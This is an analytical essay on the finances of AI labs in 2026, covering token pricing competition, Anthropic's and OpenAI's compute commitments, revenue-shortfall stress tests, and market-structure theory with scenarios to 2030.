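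Ten days before the cut, PitchBook estimated that OpenAI was already selling Luna at a loss, but this is weak evidence that the cheapest models sell below cost. PitchBook assumed that every model cost $7 per million output tokens to serve, whatever its size, and a small model probably costs much less. At $7, OpenAI would lose nearly $6 on every million output tokens from Luna at the new price of $1.20.

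### Will prices rise or fall?

Axios' *Don't get used to cheap AI*, from March 2026, forecast that prices would rise once labs had to satisfy public investors. May Habib, the head of Writer, which sells AI tools to businesses, said labs would raise prices "because they have to". The article compared the labs with Uber and Amazon, which attracted customers with low prices before they made a profit.

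The hypothetical lab from the earlier sections has $60 million left after serving costs and needs $75 million to break even. It can't assume customers will pay more just because it needs the revenue. The price that would close the $15 million gap depends on how customers respond to a price change.

| Customers' response to a price change | What the lab would have to do |
|---|---|
| They buy the same number of tokens | Raise prices by 15% |
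| They spend the same amount of money | Raise prices by 60% and sell 37.5% fewer tokens |
| They buy 56% more when prices fall by 20%, and respond similarly to other changes | No price is enough; the best is a 20% cut, which leaves $62.5 million |

In the last case, the lab has to reduce its costs or offer something that customers value more.

The comparison with Uber also leaves out how quickly serving a model gets cheaper. Much of a ride's cost is the driver's pay, which doesn't fall by half every year. Before the prospectus came out, Rolfes estimated Anthropic's gross margin at 44% and thought it had to reach about 70% for the company to meet its commitments. Later estimates put it at 70% to 85%, though Anthropic hadn't raised the list price of any existing model. Anthropic said Opus 5.5 needed less compute to serve than Opus 5 and was priced accordingly.

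The opposite forecast, that rivals will undercut any lab with a wide margin, fits the events of 2026 better. In July, PitchBook expected the leading labs to defend their premium prices, and said that a cut of 15% or more to a flagship model's price by the end of August would prove it wrong. OpenAI cut Sol's price by more than that on 21 August. *What AI slowdown?* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic released cheaper models within hours of each other in September. *Anthropic debuts updated Claude Fable and Mythos models* (Forlini, 2026), citing The Information, says that Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, gained ground on Claude Code because it cost less. Fable 5.2 then undercut GPT-6 Astra by 20%, and OpenAI soon released GPT-6.2 Astra at Fable 5.2's standard input and output prices.

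A lab that undercuts its rivals earns less on each token. If serving costs stay the same, a lab with an 85% margin has to sell 31% more tokens to make up for a 20% price cut, and a lab with a 33% margin has to sell about two and a half times as many as before. If a lab's wide margin comes from cheaper serving, a rival with higher costs can't match its price for long. The rival also needs enough chips to serve the customers it wins, and money for its own next model.

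Prices for a given level of ability will probably keep falling, even after the labs go public. Customers may still spend more in total as they give models more work, and a lab with a clear lead can charge more for its newest model. Prices could rise across the industry if several competitors left the market or chips became much scarcer.

Anthropic and OpenAI have more to fear from companies that can pay for development out of other businesses. PitchBook says that Meta can sell tokens near or below cost because it earns its money from advertising, and that Google is in an even stronger position because it also has a frontier model and makes its own chips. Meta doesn't price all its models low, and its stronger Muse Wonder costs $6.95 per task. But in the two-lab example, if B's parent company let it charge $1 instead of $2, A could charge only $7, and A's profit after development would fall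 from $200 million to $100 million. Offering the lower price would cost B very little, because A would still keep the customers.

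## Testing whether a lab can survive a revenue shortfall

A lab has to reserve compute long before it knows how much its customers will spend. Building or reserving a data centre takes one to two years, according to Fortune (2026), and in that time revenue may grow several-fold or stall. The lab has to turn customers away or rent chips at short notice if it reserves too little, and its revenue won't cover what it owes if it reserves too much.

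Amodei described the second danger in his February 2026 interview with Patel. Anthropic's revenue had been growing about tenfold a year, and at that rate it could pass $1 trillion by the time new data centres were ready. If he bought enough compute to match that forecast and revenue came to only $800 billion, he said, "there's no hedge on Earth that could stop me from going bankrupt". If growth arrived a year late, Anthropic would have $100 billion of revenue to pay a $1 trillion bill.

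### How a short delay removes the profit

Suppose a lab has fixed all its costs for the coming year and expects a profit of 10% of revenue. A shortfall of 10% uses up that profit. If revenue grows by a factor of *g* each year, the delay in years that causes such a shortfall is:

delay = ln(1 ÷ 0.9) ÷ ln *g*

| Expected growth in a year | Delay that removes a 10% profit |
|---|---|
| 1.2 times | 7 months |
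| 2 times | 8 weeks |
| 3 times | 5 weeks |
| 10 times | 17 days |

The faster a lab expects to grow, the more precisely it has to predict when the growth will come. Amodei's answer is to plan for disappointing growth. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that he told the DealBook Summit in December 2025 that Anthropic bases its plans on roughly the 10th percentile of its forecasts, a level it expects to exceed nine times out of ten. A company that does this will usually be short of compute. The expensive short-term chips behind Anthropic's third-quarter loss are an expected result of such a policy, and their extra cost was small compared with what a large surplus of unused chips would have cost.

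Anthropic's customers have made far weaker commitments to it than it has made to buy compute. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that many customers can reduce their use or leave with little or no notice. In June 2026 the company had about $10.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come. Parekh adds that two customers supplied around a fifth of its first-half revenue.

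### What Anthropic has agreed to pay

Reports between September and November 2026 gave very different totals for Anthropic's compute commitments, mainly because they counted different kinds of contract.

| Total | Reported by | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| $517 billion | Parekh, citing The Information | Compute deals known in September |
| $542 billion to $567 billion | Forlini | $417 billion starting in 2026 or 2027, for 1 to 20 years, and $125 billion to $150 billion starting in 2028 to 2031 |
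| $630 billion | Tully | Seven service contracts and equipment leases |
| Up to $750 billion | Parekh | Cloud contracts over 7 to 10 years, chip leases, and deals still under negotiation |
| $895.4 billion | Rijo | All purchase commitments and leases, including those signed after September |
| $900.9 billion | EconoTimes | The same, eight days later, with payments to 2045 |

The middle totals nearly agree when their components are compared. Kahn counts at least $475 billion of cloud purchases, and Parekh counts more than $160 billion of chip leases. Together these come to about Tully's $630 billion. Parekh's larger figure is roughly that sum plus as much as $150 billion for unfinished deals. Forlini's total is lower, probably because it excludes $125.2 billion of equipment rent that she reports separately.

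The November totals are larger because they include many more leases. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion in Signed AI* (2026) reports that $451.2 billion of the $900.9 billion is estimated payments on leases Anthropic had signed that had not started by the end of September. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026) mentions a further $150 billion to $175 billion in likely payments under agreements with no fixed value. Including them would bring the total to more than $1 trillion.

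It is harder to establish how much of this Anthropic could cancel. Tully puts the non-cancellable part at 70% of $630 billion, or $441 billion, and AIStockWire's own count gives almost the same amount. It includes minimum payments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft that Anthropic owes whether or not it uses the chips. Anthropic can still leave those three contracts if the supplier commits a serious breach and doesn't fix it.

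Of the $895.4 billion, $213.8 billion depends on conditions or comes with a right to terminate. Anthropic could still do little to reduce its bill for the first 12 months if revenue fell short, because only $4.3 billion, or 6%, of the $69.8 billion due in that period falls under these agreements, compared with about 25% of everything due later.

The payments are also uneven.

| Period | Payments due ($ billion) | Average per year ($ billion) |
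|---|---|---|
| October 2026 to September 2027 | 70.7 | 71 |
| October 2027 to December 2030 | 380.9 | 117 |
| 2031 to 2045 | 449.3 | 30 |

Tully puts Anthropic's cash and short-term investments at $122 billion, and the November share sale raised another $81.3 billion. Together, these would cover its compute commitments for a little over two years if it had no revenue and no other costs. At the third quarter's rate, its revenue would be $68 billion a year, slightly less than its compute commitments for the next 12 months. If its other costs, excluding donations, stayed at their third-quarter level, it would need about $93 billion in revenue to break even over those 12 months. Revenue would have to average 38% more than in the third quarter, which is less than the company's growth in that quarter alone. Breaking even from 2028 to 2030 would require far more revenue.

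Some of Anthropic's outside funding could shrink during a revenue shortfall, when the company would need it most. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google can tie $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic to revenue targets. The Broadcom notes let Anthropic postpone paying rent on its chips, but the 9% interest compounds. If Anthropic borrowed the full $42 billion at once and repaid nothing for five years, it would owe about $65 billion.

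### OpenAI's commitments

AIStockWire counts $730.4 billion of signed compute contracts for OpenAI and, on the same basis, $671.5 billion for Anthropic. OpenAI's total consists of about $300 billion with Oracle, $250 billion with Microsoft, about $138 billion with Amazon, and $42.4 billion with the smaller suppliers CoreWeave and Cerebras. OpenAI's contracts equal about 18 years of its revenue at the August rate, while Anthropic's equal 10 years of its revenue at the third-quarter rate.

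Larger totals for OpenAI, such as $1.4 trillion, mix signed contracts with announcements and plans. Matsuoka's *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026–2030* (2026) notes that one widely quoted item, a $100 billion investment by Nvidia, was only a letter of intent and stalled early in the year.

OpenAI could cancel part of the $42.4 billion. AIStockWire found no document showing whether it can cancel the other $688 billion, so OpenAI's contracts may be either more flexible than Anthropic's or less flexible. ServerNews' *Oracle насобирала деньги на расширение ИИ-инфраструктуры OpenAI* (2026) reports that Oracle now has all the money it needs for its current round of building. That makes it more likely that OpenAI will receive the capacity and have to pay for it.

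Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, describes a July presentation in which OpenAI forecast spending $856 billion on compute and infrastructure from 2026 to 2030. Over the same years, revenue would rise from $36 billion to $350 billion, and the company would use $278 billion of cash, down from the $305 billion it had expected in May. Stan explains that cash use can fall while spending rises because partners finance much of the construction.

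If OpenAI's revenue ran a year late from 2027 onward and the company couldn't reduce its spending, it would use $592 billion of cash over the five years to 2030 instead of $278 billion. Its 2027 revenue would only match 2026's $36 billion, and the $350 billion expected in 2030 would arrive after the period ended. Total revenue would therefore be $314 billion lower, whatever revenue was expected in the years between.

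### Delaying revenue by a year

The next example uses round numbers close to Anthropic's. A lab has agreed to pay $70 billion for compute in the first year and $120 billion in the second, and cannot cancel any of it. It has $200 billion in cash and a serving margin of 85%. Kahn puts the cost of serving Anthropic's customers at $2.4 billion on first-half revenue of $16.3 billion, which supports such a margin. But the same article gives a research compute cost larger than the company's total compute bill, so at least one of its numbers is wrong.

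The revenue forecasts and other costs are assumptions. In the delayed case, revenue stays at its current level for a year, and the lab notices early enough to hold back its other costs too.

| $ billion | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Planned revenue | 130 | 220 |
| Compute | 70 | 120 |
| Other costs | 40 | 65 |
| **Planned result** | **20** | **35** |
| Delayed revenue | 70 | 130 |
| Compute | 70 | 120 |
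| Other costs | 25 | 40 |
| **Delayed result** | **−25** | **−30** |

The shortfall turns a planned profit of $55 billion over two years into a loss of $55 billion, even though every customer remains profitable to serve. The lab survives, with $145 billion in cash left. If revenue instead stayed at $70 billion, and compute spending stayed at $120 billion after the first year, the lab would lose $25 billion in the first year and $75 billion in each year after that. Its cash would last a little over three years.

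The lab could try to close the first year's gap by cutting development. Serving $70 billion of revenue at an 85% margin uses only about $10 billion of compute, so the other $60 billion of compute is for development. But the lab owes that money whether or not its researchers use the chips. If it also spends $10 billion on research staff and data, stopping all development would save only that $10 billion, unless it could rent the spare chips to someone else. The table shows the effect of renting them out for half of what the lab pays.

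| Development cut | Saved without renting out chips ($ billion) | Saved if it rents them out ($ billion) | First-year result if it rents them out ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | −25 |
| A quarter | 2.5 | 10 | −15 |
| Half | 5 | 20 | −5 |
| All | 10 | 40 | 15 |

The lab has to weigh these savings against the revenue it would lose later. Its revenue rises from $70 billion in the first year to $130 billion in the second, so each further month of delay reduces second-year revenue by about $5 billion. Nearly all of that is lost profit, because the lab has already bought the compute to serve those customers.

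Cutting development by half saves at most $20 billion, so it helps the lab's finances only if it delays later revenue by less than four months. If half the research produced half the progress, a year of the cut would delay the next models by six months and cost $30 billion. On the same assumption, a quarter cut would save $10 billion and cost $15 billion. Cuts would therefore worsen the lab's finances over the two years unless it could find research that contributed little. Some such research probably exists, because the last experiments a lab runs are usually less useful than the first. If a quarter cut delayed new models by only a month, it would save $5 billion more than it cost.

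A lab about to run out of cash might have to make the deeper cuts anyway. The lab in this example has $200 billion in the bank and doesn't have to. Its savings matter more to its survival than its ability to cut spending. With only $20 billion, it would need new investors within the first year.

The rental price would also depend on why revenue was late. If customers had moved to a rival, the rival would need chips and might pay well for them. If customers everywhere were spending less, many companies would have spare chips to rent out at the same time.

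### Who can bear development losses

Independent labs can keep making losses as long as they have cash or can raise more. On the assumptions above, Anthropic could survive about three years of stalled revenue. OpenAI's plan requires an average of $56 billion a year until 2030, from its existing cash or from new investors and lenders. *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (Deutscher, 2026) describes a November investment that would cover about ten weeks of that. If OpenAI raised the whole $278 billion at the same valuation, the new investors would own about 18% of the company. If a loss of confidence halved the valuation, existing owners would have to give up 31% to raise the same amount.

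Some of the labs' investors are also their suppliers. Grogan (2026), in *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, argues that cloud companies have less reason than ordinary investors to press the labs to spend less, because the labs spend much of the money on the cloud companies' own services. Amazon invested $8 billion in Anthropic and valued its stake at $60.6 billion by February 2026. Such an investor might support a lab for longer than others would, because it would lose a large customer if the lab failed. But it would have less to offer if demand for AI fell, because its investments and its cloud sales would suffer at the same time.

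Google and Meta can probably bear losses longest. They can pay for development out of advertising and other businesses, and neither has to show that its models earn back their costs by a particular date. Their resources have limits, though. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) reports that Google planned to raise $80 billion for its AI build-out, and Radar Digital reported in October that Meta was seeking up to $95 billion from a share sale. Shareholders who are asked for that much money may want to know when the spending will pay off.

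SpaceX is less secure than it first appears. It raised $75 billion when it went public in June, according to CBS News, and its AI business brought its first profit as a public company. But much of that business is renting chips to competitors. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* describes one contract under which Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, with a right to cancel. If Anthropic left, SpaceX would lose $15 billion a year that could support its own models.

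Open-weight developers can survive on much less money. Matsuoka estimates that matching the previous generation of leading models costs about $40 million in 2026, while a new frontier training run costs about $1.5 billion. A developer with modest revenue could still run out of money. Z.ai's compute bill in early 2025, for example, was seven times its revenue. But a patient parent company or government can cover losses of that size for many years. Matsuoka expects Chinese state support to continue through a downturn that would force Western companies to cut back.

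Companies that only host other developers' models have no development losses, but they do have to pay for chips, and the cost depends heavily on the year of purchase. Matsuoka measures this cost per petabyte of data the chips read from memory. A host that buys new chips in 2026 pays about 17 cents per petabyte, including the purchase price. An owner that has already recovered the purchase price of its older chips pays about 5 cents. A new host could therefore fail even if it never trained a model.

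### Why a larger market may not support more labs

The economist John Sutton gave a reason to doubt that the market will support more labs as AI revenue grows in *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991). Some sunk (unrecoverable) costs are roughly fixed, like the price of the smallest workable factory. Others are endogenous, meaning companies choose how much to spend to win customers, as they do with advertising or research.

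In a simple version of the theory, *N* similar labs share a market in which customers spend *S* in total. Each lab earns *S* ÷ *N*² before paying its development cost *F*. *N* is squared because more competitors reduce both each lab's share of the market and its margin. If *F* is fixed, labs enter until *S* ÷ *N*² = *F*, so *N* = √(*S* ÷ *F*), and a market four times as large supports twice as many labs.

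Now suppose that better models win customers, and that development cost rises with quality to the power *β*. Each lab improves its model until a little more quality costs as much as it earns. Two conditions then hold:

- spending on quality: 2*S*(*N* − 1)² ÷ *N*³ = *βF*
- entry of new labs: *S* ÷ *N*² = *F*

Dividing the first by the second gives (*N* − 1)² ÷ *N* = *β* ÷ 2, because market size cancels out. If *β* is 3, meaning a model twice as good costs eight times as much, *N* is about 3.2 and the market has room for three labs.

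| Customer spending ($ billion) | Labs if development always costs $1 billion | Labs if quality wins customers | Development spending by each of those labs ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 3 | 10 |
| 400 | 20 | 3 | 40 |
| 1,600 | 40 | 3 | 158 |

In the second case, a growing market leads to more expensive models instead of more competitors. A fourth lab would lose money at any market size, because it would have to match the others' spending with a smaller share of the revenue. Under this theory, the three remaining labs wouldn't necessarily make large profits, since they spend most of what they earn on keeping up with one another.

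The frontier labs resemble this case in some ways. Their development spending has grown along with their revenue, and customers pay more for the best models. In late May 2026, Anthropic received about 42% of the revenue on OpenRouter from 11% of the tokens, according to Matsuoka. Its average token brought in about six times as much revenue as the average token from other companies.

The theory assumes that a company has to pay for its own quality, so cheap imitation is a problem for it. Grogan thinks this assumption has already failed. In April 2024 Amodei expected training runs to cost $5 billion to $10 billion by 2025 or 2026. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, which matched OpenAI's o1 model at a reported training cost of under $6 million. Grogan also points out that OpenAI used less pretraining compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, and got a better model through more work after pretraining.

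Both examples are good evidence that a huge pretraining run does not by itself keep rivals out. They are weaker evidence about development spending as a whole, because final training runs are only a small part of it. OpenAI's total development spending still more than doubled in the year it released GPT-5.

Companies that imitate frontier models also depend on the labs that develop them. Matsuoka expects the cost of matching the previous generation to fall to about $5 million by 2030, partly because developers can start from free open models and train on the output of stronger ones. The cost of a frontier training run would by then rise to between $18 billion and $38 billion. The lower figure is based on training compute growing 2.5-fold a year while the price of each unit falls 25% a year. The higher figure is based on the same growth, but with the price falling only 10% a year because memory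 chips remain scarce.

Sutton's theory can accommodate this if the market has two parts. A few labs would compete on quality for customers who pay a premium, while many developers and hosts would sell older capabilities cheaply. The number of frontier labs would stay small as the market grew, but how much they could afford to spend would depend on how long imitators took to catch up, which has recently been around four to six months. If that fell to a few weeks, a lab could not earn back $18 billion while it was ahead, and only companies with other reasons to build frontier models would continue.

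Investors may also keep more labs in business than customer revenue alone would. According to Axios, AI is unlikely to become a winner-take-all market because most large investors will put money into all the leading companies. Such funding can delay the outcome Sutton's theory predicts, but the weaker labs will still need enough customers eventually.

### Five scenarios to 2030

Matsuoka's scenarios depend mainly on whether demand for tokens grows quickly enough to fill the data centres that companies plan to build. Announced plans would increase capacity about 2.6-fold by 2029. Meanwhile, more efficient models and software reduce the amount of memory traffic behind each token by about 30% a year. If token use grows by a factor of *g* a year, chips are 90% busy in 2029 when:

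(0.7 × *g*)³ = 0.9 × 2.64

This gives *g* = 1.9, so token use has to roughly double every year. The required growth falls to 1.6 times a year if efficiency improves by only 15% annually, and rises to 2.4 times if it improves by 45%. The other main assumption is about whether prices for the best models stay high or fall along with those of cheaper ones.

| Scenario | Probability | Main conditions | Result for frontier labs |
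|---|---|---|---|
| Rotating landlord oligopoly | 25% | Demand grows about as fast as needed | They rent from companies with older, cheaper chips |
| Jevons absorption | 20% | Token use grows at least 2.5-fold a year | They keep a lasting premium |
| System-layer re-differentiation | 18% | Premium prices hold | They handle the hardest requests, while other software directs the rest to cheaper models |
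| Commoditization crash | 25% | Token use grows less than 1.7-fold a year, premium prices fall, or both | At least one major lab needs new capital or merges |
| Geopolitical bifurcation | 12% | Governments restrict trade in models | Western labs regain pricing power at home |

These probabilities are personal judgements and have changed a lot. Over five rounds of revision, the probability of the crash scenario started at 15%, reached 30%, and ended at 25%. The capacity calculation is more useful because anyone can repeat it with new data.

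Matsuoka's warning signs also include a price cut of more than 30% on a leading closed model. OpenAI's price cut to Sol in August nearly met that criterion, but the company launched a more expensive model a month later, so premium prices had not simply fallen along with those of cheaper models.

Analysts at SemiAnalysis are much less worried, at least about Anthropic. In the discussion that 许 reports, Jeremie Eliahou Ontiveros said that some of Anthropic's agreements with cloud companies and SpaceX commit it for only 90 days. He compared Anthropic's $500 billion of commitments and $80 billion of annualised revenue with OpenAI's earlier $1.4 trillion and $20 billion. He thought Anthropic could manage the payments fairly easily with $200 billion in cash after the share sale.

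He spoke a week before the company reported the $895.4 billion total. That total raises commitments from 6 to about 11 times annualised revenue, though it also covers more years. The prospectus also shows that almost all the committed payments in the first 12 months are fixed, which leaves little flexibility. Any contracts with a 90-day exit may help more with capacity that Anthropic adds beyond those commitments.

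The stronger part of the reply is that demand has so far outrun supply. Parekh reports that Anthropic asked its main cloud partners for more capacity than they were willing to provide. At least 47 large American data centre projects were delayed, withdrawn or blocked in 2026, and the research firm Bernstein considers only about 35% of the pipeline credible. If 35% of the capacity growth Matsuoka expects arrived by 2029, token use would need to grow only 1.6-fold a year to keep the chips busy.

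A shortage in 2026 is weaker evidence about the period from late 2027 to 2030, when Anthropic's payments are highest. In Matsuoka's downside case, demand for chips peaks around 2028, as customers use fewer tokens for each task and move work to their own machines. In that case, Anthropic would face its largest compute bills as the shortage ended.
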